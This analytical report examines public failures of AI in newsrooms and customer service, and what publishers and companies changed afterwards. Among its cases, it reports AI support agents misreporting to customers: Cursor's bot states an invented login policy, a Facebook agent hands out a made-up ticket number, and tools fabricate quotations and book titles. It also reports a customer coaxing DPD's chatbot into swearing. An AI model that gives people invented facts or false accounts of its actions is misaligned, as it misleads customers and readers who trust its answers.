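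The two rulings can be reconciled. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's fares on its own website, and the answer sounded like an ordinary airline policy. Liang was using a general assistant, and few people would expect its developer to pay 100,000 yuan over a mistake about a campus. A shop's agent that promises 60 days for returns is much closer to the Air Canada case. If a customer coaxes the same agent into selling her a £40 kettle for £1, the shop has a better defence, because she can hardly claim she thought the offer was genuine.

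Warnings may help a company less when the agent is its official service channel. The Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings, but a shop that invites customers to ask its agent about returns can't easily argue that they were foolish to believe the answer. New York City's proposed rule would prevent a business from escaping responsibility for unlawful conduct by blaming its technology.

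## What did publishers change after public failures?

After a public failure, most publishers corrected or withdrew the faulty text, and some also punished a writer or rewrote their AI rules. Fewer changed the step that let the error through. None of the publishers below seems to have released figures showing that its changes worked.

Review before publication fails for different reasons depending on whether the editor knows that AI wrote the text. A publisher that runs an automated system knows that AI wrote the text and decides whether anyone checks it. If a reporter or freelancer uses AI without saying so, the editor assumes a person wrote the work. She may question a weak argument, but she rarely asks for proof that an interview took place.

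### Automated systems

Editors at the tech site CNET outlined each article, then expanded and edited the AI draft, but still missed many mistakes. CNET's finance team began testing the writing tool in November 2022 and published 77 short explainers, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of failures in the trade paper Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). After critics found factual errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53%.

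CNET paused its AI writing tool and made its AI disclosure more prominent after errors were found in stories the tool had drafted. Its editor-in-chief said only a small number of the stories needed substantial correction. Others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. A transposed number looks fine in a clean draft, so an editor has to redo the sum or open the source to find it.

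#### Apple's news summaries

Apple's summaries of news alerts reached readers without a human check. The iPhone feature condensed several alerts from a news app into one sentence, which appeared next to the news organisation's logo. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that a summary shown to BBC readers falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* describes another summary, based on New York Times alerts, that wrongly reported the arrest of Israel's prime minister.

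The BBC's editors had presumably checked the original alerts, but Apple's model rewrote them on each reader's phone, where no editor could see the result. The BBC complained in December 2024. Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised to make the AI's role clearer. It said at first that it wouldn't suspend the feature, but about a week later it switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

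Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted Apple to keep its AI summary feature off until there was no risk of a false headline. No test could prove that the risk was zero. Apple could have published a measured error rate instead, but it doesn't seem to have. In early January, it hadn't disclosed how many inaccurate summaries users had reported, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025).

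The summaries came back in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's next operating system. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) explains that users could choose whether to turn them on for news apps, and that each summary appeared in italics with a label crediting Apple's AI. Apple also said it had improved the summaries. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* adds that Apple included a warning in red advising users to verify the information, because a summary might change a headline's meaning.

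The label solves part of the BBC's problem by showing readers that the BBC didn't write the summary. It doesn't make the summary more accurate, and readers who open every article to check the summary save no time.

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an outside test by AI Forensics, has since found a different fault in Apple's model. In summaries of 200 artificial news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was White and more than 80% of the time when the person was Hispanic or Asian. The test didn't measure whether false headlines had become rarer.

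#### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post released Your Personal Podcast in December 2025 with faults that its own tests had already found. The product turns the paper's articles into audio episodes that match each user's reading habits. One AI model converts an article into a short script, and a second checks the script for accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*).

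Before the launch, testers rated scripts as publishable or not. In each of three rounds, between 68% and 84% failed, according to *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025). Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so the figures overstate the share with definite errors. But even if half of the failures were only precautions, about a third of the scripts in the best round were unfit to publish. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended releasing the product, with a label warning of errors.

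Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that staff had found invented and misattributed quotations within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch. Some episodes also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. The second model evidently missed these errors.

The Post kept the podcast running. A spokesperson replied that it was still in beta testing, and a note in the app told listeners to check it against the source articles. The newsroom's union asked why the paper, which corrects errors in its stories, should hold the podcast to a lower standard. Politico's union took the company to arbitration over its AI tools. MediaPost reports that Politico's deputy editor-in-chief made a similar defence of one tool, arguing that it sat outside the newsroom. Neither argument helps someone the AI has misquoted, because audiences still associate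 the words with the publisher.

Having an editor check every personalized episode would be impractical. But if the Post uses the same script for many listeners, an editor could check that script once.

It isn't clear what happened to the podcast. McQuarrie (2026), in *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences*, described it as available in June 2026, while Museum of Failure's *Washington Post AI podcasts* claims that restructuring at the paper ended it. On either account, the Post didn't drop the podcast because of its errors.

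#### Short summaries

Bloomberg began putting AI summaries on its articles in January 2025, and by late March it had removed at least 20 of them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Bloomberg had said that its subject experts evaluated the summaries to improve the model. That sounds like checking a sample after publication, which is too late for people who have already read a wrong summary.

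The Daily Beast tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the site's guardrails. Bergens Tidende's quick checks suggest that publishers have little excuse for not reviewing texts this short before publication.

#### Claims that editors review everything

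Some publishers promise to review stories before publication but still publish errors that an attentive editor would notice. London News North reported that a school in Enfield was becoming flats for older people, but the school was in Enfield, Connecticut, not the north London borough. A sister site in Liverpool ran a story about a mill in Utah, apparently because the mill's owner, Anfield Energy, shares its name with a district of Liverpool. Press Gazette's *Robot local news reporter confuses Enfield, Connecticut, with North London* found six such stories across 15 British local news sites with the same owner. The sites' owner states in its terms that professional editors or journalists approve all material. Press Gazette's request for comment bounced from one address and got no answer from the other.

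The sports site She Kicks reported the score of the 2026 Women's FA Cup Final as 2–0 instead of 4–0 and quoted a manager who had left the club the year before. The site soon removed the report, according to Press Gazette's *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites*. Mistakes like these suggest that nobody read the article, whereas a fairly careful reader could miss a transposed number at CNET.

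A publisher can also respond to criticism by claiming more review than it does. In 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that the publisher of Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium was using invented journalists with AI-generated photos. An executive told VRT that AI had written the articles entirely and that no editor had reviewed them. The publisher then replaced the invented names and added a note saying that the editorial team had reviewed and edited the AI text. Introducing such a review would be a substantial change, but adding the note without one would be worse than having no note.

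Brown Brothers Media, which owns sites such as VegOut and Space Daily, admitted in 2026 that it had used bylines for people who didn't exist. It said it had stopped in May and that human editors now approved articles. The news site Futurism still found articles that seemed to be entirely AI-written, including personal essays credited to an "editorial team". The company reportedly stopped publishing after Futurism's investigation.

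Human review needs to cover the details published with a story, such as the byline, as well as the text. In September 2026 Cleveland.com, the Plain Dealer's website, put reporter Kaitlin Durbin's name on a story that she hadn't written or read, while she was on her honeymoon. The site had hired someone specifically to fact-check AI drafts, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). It corrected the byline, which now credits a desk that uses AI and has staff review the results, and announced no other response to the mistake.

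### Reporters who trusted an AI tool

Ars Technica, a technology site, already banned AI-generated material except in labelled demonstrations when it published invented quotations attributed to the software engineer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, later said he had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog for a draft. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words ended up in his notes. He was ill at the time and didn't check the notes against the blog before using them as quotations.

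An editor would have seen ordinary quotations from an experienced reporter, and could have found the errors only by checking the blog. Ars Technica withdrew the article, apologised and dismissed Edwards. It also tightened its rules to bar reporters from using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

The new rule bans the exact step that went wrong, so it is more useful than a general reminder to be careful. But it still depends on reporters obeying it, and Ars Technica's editor-in-chief said the article had broken the old rule. A program that compared each quotation with the blog would have caught the mistake whether or not Edwards followed the rules.

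The New York Times made a similar mistake that spring with Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader. An AI tool presented its summary of his views as a quotation, and the reporter didn't check it. In the invented remark, supposedly from a speech in March, Poilievre called politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". A search of the speech for that word would have found nothing. More than two weeks after publication, the paper corrected the article, using a real quotation from a speech in April.

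Two Danish newspapers published false material after an AI tool answered without the right source. A Berlingske journalist wanted a tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and made up the summary. The paper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. At Politiken, someone produced a fact box about an author with an open AI tool instead of the paper's own tool, which uses its archive. The box contained false claims about the author's prizes and books, and nobody did the human check that Politiken's procedures required. Politiken corrected the box and began reviewing its guidelines. Newsroom software could prevent the Berlingske mistake by blocking summaries until someone attaches the article.

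#### Errors that came back

A publisher can correct an article without fixing what caused the error. In February 2026 the media site Mediaite apologised because its newsletter One Sheet had attributed quotations to a rival, Status, that Status hadn't published. In April, One Sheet misquoted Status again, and Mediaite suspended the author, Colby Hall. Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors* reports that Hall kept notes on dozens of newsletters in a spreadsheet. He blamed his own data entry and said he used AI only in a limited way, so AI may not have caused every error. Whatever the cause, the mistakes were likely to return until someone checked his notes against the original newsletters.

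Peter Vandermeersch, the senior Mediahuis journalist who had urged colleagues to keep human oversight, also had an early warning when he noticed AI-made quotations in two of his blog posts late in 2025, but he didn't correct them. The Dutch newspaper NRC later published an investigation by Menno van den Bos, who found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, who apologised and said he had trusted AI summaries of reports. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people he misquoted objects that blaming a chatbot offers little accountability.

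### Freelancers and outside suppliers

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer recommended summer books that didn't exist. A freelancer had used an AI agent to make the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. King Features had a strict policy against AI, but the freelancer didn't disclose using it. The Sun-Times published the section containing the list without having its editorial team review it or telling readers that it came from outside the newspaper. Looking up the titles in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes, but each company apparently assumed someone else had checked them.

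King Features stopped working with the freelancer. The Sun-Times removed the section from its digital edition and now requires outside material to meet its editorial standards and carry a clear label. The newspaper's response is better, because another freelancer could make the same mistake. The new policy will prevent errors only if the paper also gives an editor time to read what it buys.

#### Writers who don't exist

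Sometimes both the article and its author are fake. In 2025 Wired withdrew a story by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelancer, and admitted that it had run the story without a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review. Business Insider had published two essays by a contributor with a false identity. After an investigation, it removed 38 essays and tightened its checks on writers.

In 2026 the journal Science published a news article by someone impersonating Caroline Williams, a real freelance journalist. The managing news editor later said that his team would need to speak to writers by phone or video, though he admitted that this was probably not a perfect system either. More editing wouldn't necessarily have helped. Williams, who later saw the original draft, called it clunky and said that several rounds of editing had made it publishable, but the editors had never spoken to the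 writer. They withdrew the article three months after publication, when they saw Williams's warnings online. Two of its quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories.

The Ottawa Citizen went further after publishing three opinion pieces by "Daniel Robson", who doesn't seem to be a real person. New opinion writers must now be based in Ottawa or spend time there often, meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photo. These rules will be hard to meet for an impostor abroad, but also for an honest writer in another province. The meeting confirms that the writer exists, but she could still have used AI or got her facts wrong.

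#### Undisclosed use without a known error

Publishers disagree about whether undisclosed AI use is a failure if the article contains no known error. In August 2026 the Financial Times put a note on an opinion piece by a Harvard professor who had broken the paper's rules by using AI to condense it. Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, on the grounds that the opinion was his own. The two papers disagree about authorship, and neither said in its response how carefully an editor had checked the facts.

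Publishers that want to enforce a ban can use detection software. In a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% said their publication couldn't reliably check for unauthorised AI use. Press Gazette, which ran the survey, has helped to develop a detection tool and benefits if editors worry about this. Detection software might have flagged some of the fake freelancers' articles. It would be less useful in a case like Ars Technica's, where a person says he wrote the article himself and only the quotations were wrong.

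### Which responses addressed the cause?

The table compares the responses in ten cases.

| Case | Why the error got through | Response | Did it address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET | Editors missed errors in AI drafts | Correction, pause, clearer labelling | Only while the tool was off |
| Apple | AI rewrote alerts where no editor could see them | Withdrawal, then a return with labels and warnings | Partly. Readers know that AI wrote the summary, but no editor checks it |
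| Chicago Sun-Times | No editor reviewed material from a supplier | Withdrawal, labelling, stricter rules for suppliers | Yes, if an editor now reads the material |
| King Features | A freelancer hid his use of AI | Ended work with the freelancer | No. Another freelancer could do the same |
| The Washington Post | Managers released a product that had failed its tests | Continued, with a warning | No |
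| Ars Technica | The reporter didn't compare quotations with the source | Withdrawal, dismissal, a narrower rule on AI | Partly. Reporters still have to obey the rule |
| The New York Times (Poilievre) | The reporter didn't check an AI summary | Correction | No |
| Mediaite | The author's notes misquoted other newsletters | Corrections, then suspension | The first correction didn't, because the errors returned |
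| Science | Editors never spoke to the writer | Withdrawal, plans for phone and video calls | Mostly, for false identities |
| Ottawa Citizen | Editors hadn't confirmed that the writer existed | Withdrawal, meetings in person | Yes, for false identities |

Punishing a writer may make colleagues more careful, but it doesn't help an editor find the next false quotation. It can also distract from a manager's share of the blame, as Green warned about human oversight in government. At the Post, no reporter had broken a rule. Managers released the podcast despite knowing the test results, so it would be useful to let the newsroom block a release that fails its tests.

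The Ottawa Citizen's rule addresses the paper's own failure most directly, because an editor can't easily overlook a meeting that never happened. Rules that tell people to check more carefully are weaker, because Politiken and Berlingske already had them and automation bias affects even conscientious reporters.

Publishers have mostly reported audits of old work. CNET found 41 articles to correct, Business Insider found many more doubtful essays, and Ars Technica reviewed its recent work and found no further problems. These audits show how far a failure had spread, but not whether the new controls work. The Post could repeat its pass-or-fail test on new scripts, give testers the same instructions, and publish the result. Ars Technica could check every quotation in a random sample of 100 articles each year and report how many didn't match the source.

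### Why the cases can't give an error rate

A list of public failures leaves out correct articles and unnoticed errors. Bloomberg's 20 withdrawn summaries would be 2% of 1,000 summaries or 0.2% of 10,000. The reporter found them with a Google search, so the true number may be higher.

Even a count with a known total can mislead. In *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) examined 250 articles that quoted experts in five British newspapers. They found 24 experts who didn't exist, couldn't be traced or weren't named. That is nearly 10%, but they had chosen newspapers that had published fake experts before. CNET audited every article, so its 53% is a true rate, but it applies only to one tool used by one team around the end of 2022.

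The cases are also skewed towards errors that someone had a reason to notice and publicise. The BBC saw its logo beside a false headline, and Status knew that it hadn't published the words One Sheet attributed to it. A New York Times reader recognised parts of a Guardian review in a book review that a freelancer had written with AI. If an AI-written story gives the wrong repair cost for a town's swimming pool, the only reader who knows the right figure may be the council's engineer, and she may not bother to complain.

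## What did companies change after customer service failures?

After a public failure, most companies corrected the wrong answer, then restricted the agent or switched it off. None of the companies below seems to have published error rates from before and after its changes, so there is little evidence that customers now get better answers.

Headlines about failed AI often cover three different situations: the agent gave wrong answers, the company kept too few people to take the calls the agent couldn't finish, or the company decided to spend more on service. Better testing can fix wrong answers, but callers will still wait a long time for a person if the company has too few staff.

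### Wrong answers

#### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching devices logged them out. One emailed support and soon got a reply from "Sam", an AI agent, falsely stating that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

According to an Ars Technica report reposted by CCStartup (2025), the customer didn't suspect that Sam was a machine, and other users took the customer's Reddit post as official confirmation of the false rule. Many programmers work on several machines, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

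Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit that no such policy existed and that a "front-line AI support bot" had given an incorrect response. He added that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*, Fortune). He later wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that Cursor had refunded the customer and now labelled AI replies to support emails.

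A label would have given the customer a reason to doubt the answer, but it wouldn't have corrected it. Cursor was still looking into the bug, so Sam probably had no correct explanation to give. Cursor could have dealt with the cause more directly by letting the agent state only policies that appear in an approved text, and by sending any fault those texts don't explain to a person. A label also wouldn't have helped another customer, who stopped using the product. She told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned reply several times, probably written by AI, without solving her problem.

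Cursor remained enthusiastic about automated support. By December 2025, an AI help desk was handling 80% of its employees' support tickets, according to Nolan (2025) in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*. This figure is weak evidence of how well automated support serves customers, because an employee who gets a strange answer can ask a colleague.

#### A typo and a made-up ticket

An agent can also repeat a company's mistake. In 2026 the toilet paper seller Who Gives A Crap emailed subscribers about a price rise but mistyped 48 rolls as 24. When a customer wrote back to check, the company's AI agent confirmed that the subscription would change from 48 rolls at $66.00 to 24 rolls at $69.50, and apologised for "unclear messaging". In fact, the price of 48 rolls was rising from $66.00 to $69.50, as CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* reports.

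The company switched the agent off and said it had corrected the root cause, but did not publicly explain what that was. CX Foundation (2026) reported that the company was still deciding what role AI should have in its customer support. If the agent took the figure from the faulty email, checking its answer against that email would not have revealed the error. A simple calculation would have revealed it, because the true price rise was about 5%, while the version the agent confirmed would have more than doubled the price per roll. The company could have had software hold any message with such a large increase for human review, including its own original email.

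In April 2026, a Facebook AI support agent gave an invented ticket number to a customer who had asked about a routine account update. It admitted this when the customer questioned it. A made-up ticket can do more harm than an open refusal, because the customer stops looking for help and waits for a reply that isn't coming. The company can prevent this error by having the ticketing software insert the number, so that one appears only if a ticket exists.

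Some companies may prefer to insure against such mistakes. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes policies, launched at Lloyd's of London in May 2025, that cover legal claims from customers harmed by a faulty AI product. Such a policy could pay for a case like *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but most customers who get a wrong answer never sue.

#### Chatbots that strayed from their job

Most of the earlier scandals involved chatbots that discussed subjects they should have avoided. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot Tessa after it gave dieting advice to people who had come for help with an eating disorder. The charity was also closing its telephone helpline, so these users were losing the obvious way to talk to a person instead.

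In January 2024, a customer of the British delivery firm DPD couldn't get help finding a missing parcel. He asked the company's chatbot to write a poem criticising DPD and then to swear, and it did both (University of Sydney, 2026). DPD blamed an update and took the chatbot down. One post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*.

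Two Australian retailers had similar trouble more recently. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that Olive, the supermarket chain Woolworths' AI assistant, talked to customers about its "mother". In later tests, Olive also gave unclear or wrong answers about prices. The hardware chain Bunnings' AI assistant explained how to replace the plug on an extension cord, a job that is illegal in Queensland without a licence. Woolworths adjusted its system, and Bunnings tightened its safeguards.

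The price errors deserved more attention than the chatbot's stories about its family, because a shopper may pay a wrong price without noticing. Bunnings's error was also more dangerous than DPD's swearing. The Bunnings answer was on topic and presumably sounded helpful, so a filter for rude or irrelevant replies would have missed it.

Narrowing what an agent may discuss makes it less useful. Bret Taylor, who runs Sierra, told a conference that removing all of an agent's freedom defeats the purpose of using one. A hardware shop could compromise by letting its assistant discuss paint freely but give only approved answers to electrical questions.

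McDonald's ended a trial of AI voice ordering at US drive-throughs in 2024, after customers shared videos of absurd orders. Taco Bell said in 2025 that it was reconsidering where to use a similar system. Mistakes in fast-food orders are easier to fix than wrong answers about a returns policy, because a customer who hears or sees the order before paying can correct it, and an employee is usually close enough to take over.

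### Meta's password resets

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords and change profile settings, according to *New AI tools for Facebook, Instagram to 'reduce friction'* (Malinga, 2026). The largest failure of the year began on 17 April, when attackers started exploiting a flaw in an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts. They requested password resets for other people's accounts, and the system sent them the links.

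Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, 44 days after it began. The Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. Meta treats that number as an upper limit, according to The Decoder. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general describes the accounts in that state as potentially compromised. Anyone who got into an account could have read the owner's private messages, contact details and date of birth. Meta said it had no evidence that the attackers had copied data, but it didn't rule this out.

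Meta argued that the AI tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in separate code that should have checked that the email address in a request belonged to the account. That may well be true, but Meta had still connected an agent to a powerful action and relied on a check that didn't work. As a result, those links were sent without authorisation.

Meta disabled the tool, reset the affected users' passwords and made those users pass a security check. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes. These changes address the cause more precisely than a label or a new instruction to the agent would, though Meta hasn't shown that an outside test confirmed the repair.

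Having an employee approve each reset might not have helped. An employee who saw only a polite request from someone locked out of an account would probably have approved it. The employee could have spotted the mismatch if the screen had also shown the registered address, but ordinary software can compare two addresses faster and without mistakes from fatigue.

Sampled review would have been more useful here because it could have shown that the automatic check was broken. If 1% of resets had gone to a wrong address, comparing the addresses in 300 random resets would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one, while reading only the conversations might have found none.

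Discounts and refunds need a similar limit outside the agent. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British business whose chatbot reportedly gave a customer 80% off, though the story comes from an unverified social media post. A spending cap in the payment system would block such a discount until an employee approved it. None of the companies in these cases seems to have announced such a rule after its failure.

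### Too few people at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) reversed 45 job cuts in August 2025 after a staffing mistake, though many reports presented the reversal as a failure of its AI. The bank had installed a voice bot to sort incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). In July it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*).

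CBA claimed that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. It said calls were rising, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank then admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and let them stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout, Information Age reported. It also promised to review its internal processes.

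The two sides could both have been right about the calls. The bot could have taken 2,000 calls a week off the staff while the total rose by more than that for other reasons. But even the bank's figure looks like weak support for cutting 45 jobs, since it comes to 44 calls a week for each job, or about nine per working day. If an employee can handle 40 calls a day, ten people could handle 2,000 calls a week. The bank may have expected the bot to save time in other ways, such as by sending callers to the right department, but it apparently didn't publish a calculation.

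In *Helper or Troublemaker?*, Li, Cai and Liu (2025) studied an airline that introduced an AI service agent. Customers became less likely to complain, but the length of calls to human staff didn't change significantly. Customers raised more new topics once they reached a person, which may have used up the time the AI saved.

A bank can avoid CBA's mistake by running the bot for several months before cutting any jobs, and measuring how long customers wait for a person at the busiest times. CBA protected the jobs by reversing its decision, but it doesn't seem to have reported whether customers now reach a person faster.

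### Klarna's change of strategy

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm said to have replaced its staff with AI and regretted it. Klarna gives a different account, which fits the public evidence better, although most of that evidence comes from the company itself.

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. That is about 3,300 chats a month per agent, or roughly 20 an hour, so many of the chats must have been short and simple. Klarna also stopped hiring. Fortune (2024) reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, used an AI-generated version of himself to present financial results, to suggest that AI could eventually replace every job.

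In May 2025 he sounded less certain, telling Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that the company would invest in human support. Fortune (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents.

#### Did the AI fail?

Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that Klarna had changed course after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations. He gave no evidence, and Klarna's own statements don't mention such complaints. Siemiatkowski admitted to lower quality, but he could have meant slow or impersonal service as easily as false answers.

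| What critics concluded | What Klarna said |
|---|---|
| Klarna abandoned its AI assistant | The assistant still handled about two-thirds of enquiries in 2025 |
| Klarna rehired the staff it had replaced | It was testing freelance agents who log in from home, partly to replace agents it outsourced |
| The assistant gave poor service | Response times had improved by 82% since launch, and repeat issues had fallen by 25% |

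Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents* gives the two-thirds figure, and 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service* reports the improvements. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* reports that Siemiatkowski called the move a shift in priorities, not a reversal on AI.

"Rehired" is an especially doubtful description of what Klarna did. Finextra reported that Klarna had shrunk from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in a year through natural attrition. The new remote workers were supposed to replace a few thousand outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If that happened, Klarna could employ fewer people in customer service while advertising more human service.

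Klarna's figures don't prove that its assistant was accurate. A fast reply can be wrong, and repeat issues can fall because customers have given up. The 25% drop in repeat issues is still the most useful claim, and Klarna could strengthen it by publishing how it counted them and how many customers abandoned their chats.

The assistant's workload seems to have grown from the equivalent of 700 full-time agents. By early 2026 Klarna put it at more than 850, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, which also describes a plan to use people for VIP service and AI for easy questions. The increase could reflect more customers as well as a more capable assistant. The plan makes it important who counts as a VIP, although AB 1609 will also let a large company's ordinary customers in California ask for a person.

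### What makes a handoff work?

A company can keep enough staff and still hand conversations over to them too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It reports an experiment at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, which helped run the study.

In August 2024, Taobao randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. One group handled every chat themselves. The other supervised an AI agent on a small set of standard requests and handled all other chats themselves. These workers could take over from the agent at any time, and monitoring software passed them a chat if the request was too hard or the customer seemed frustrated.

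The table covers 11,069 chats that the agent started and compares them with similar chats that people handled from the beginning. Customers rated the service from one to five. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

| Who finished the chat | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, alone | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
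| A worker, after software found the request too hard | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| A worker who chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower, possibly by chance | 0.52 lower |
| A worker, after software detected frustration | 9% | 41% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

Handoffs from the AI agent to a human worker went well when the agent met a request it couldn't handle, but badly when the software transferred the chat only after the customer was frustrated. In those later handoffs, the workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution, though their replies showed about as much empathy as in other handoffs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the workers gave up because they saw little chance of rescuing the conversation.

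Late handoffs probably explain only part of the low ratings. The company randomly assigned workers to groups, but which customers became frustrated was not random. The last row of the table contains only chats that had already gone badly. The comparison chats had similar customers and subjects, but those customers may not have been as angry. A fairer test would have the software randomly hand over half of the troubled chats early and the other half late.

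Pay may also matter, because Alibaba apparently paid workers for these standard chats only by the number they handled, without the quality bonus it applied to other chats. Workers therefore had little financial reason to spend ten minutes calming an angry customer. But pay can't explain why they tried harder in the other two kinds of handoff, since it was the same.

Customers in the first row came back about as often as customers served by people, which suggests that the agent solved about as many problems, but they rated it much lower. By a rough calculation, these chats account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings for standard requests because there were so many of them. Improving only the handoffs would therefore leave most of the dissatisfaction in place.

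Wang and colleagues found no significant change in ratings across all chats, so the problem with standard requests did not show up in the overall average. Those requests made up only about 6% of chats, and ratings for the rest rose slightly, probably because workers could give them more attention.

#### Passing on the conversation

Several software companies now sell systems that pass the AI's conversation with a customer to the employee who takes over, so that customers don't have to explain the problem twice. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that a company can set Salesforce's agent to offer a transfer to a person if it hasn't solved the problem within a fixed time, and that the employee then opens the same console the AI used. A virtual agent from Genesys can verify a caller and pass on the full history.

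A full chat history saves time, but many handoffs to the Taobao workers failed even though they could already watch the agent's chats. The timing of the handoff is at least as important. In the broken kettle case, the agent could offer to transfer the customer to an employee when she first repeats her question, instead of waiting until she loses her temper. The employee also needs the authority to issue the refund.

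#### Blaming the chatbot

When an employee takes over after a chatbot's wrong answer, the easiest explanation to give the customer is that the chatbot made a mistake. In *AI as A Scapegoat*, Chen, Yang and Fu (2025) set out to measure the effect of giving that explanation. They obtained three months of 2024 chats from a Chinese maker of smart bathroom fittings that sells through Taobao. Business Fundas describes an unusual arrangement in which the chatbot replies whenever the employee hasn't done so within two seconds, so a customer may hear from both in the same conversation.

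The researchers used a language model to find chats in which an employee blamed the chatbot, and three postgraduates checked 200 of its labels by hand. The researchers planned to compare the tone of customers' messages and whether customers bought something within two days. They predicted that blaming the chatbot would make customers think better of the employee but worse of the company, and so buy less.

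Those are predictions. The paper describes work in progress and reports no results, so it isn't evidence that shifting blame costs a company sales. If the prediction is right, employees will get higher satisfaction scores for shifting blame even though it hurts their employer.

Companies should let employees admit that a chatbot was wrong, because customers need to know which answer to believe. Air Canada would have had a better case if its employee had corrected the chatbot on the phone. A company could ask employees to log each time they tell a customer the chatbot was wrong, so that someone can check the claim and fix the error.

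#### Who pays when a person finishes?

Pricing can encourage or discourage handoffs. Since 18 May 2026, the software company Zendesk has treated conversations that AI starts and a person finishes as a separate category. PYMNTS reports in one place that Zendesk doesn't charge for them and in another that it charges for them separately, so the price is unclear. Either way, a business using Zendesk no longer has to pay the same AI fee when a customer asks for a person as when the AI agent completes the conversation.

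When a software vendor doesn't charge for handoffs to staff, the company has less reason to obstruct them, but the vendor has more. Suppose the vendor charges $1 for each conversation its agent finishes and nothing for those it passes to staff. If the shop in the earlier example hid its button for reaching a person, the vendor's earnings would rise from $700 to $800, although its agent would solve no more problems.

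Charging only for solved problems would remove that reward if the customer, or a later check of the records, determined which problems were solved. If the vendor's own software determines this, the vendor has a reason to count abandoned chats as solved. A flat fee per conversation avoids both incentives, but the vendor then earns the same amount whether or not the agent solves the problem.

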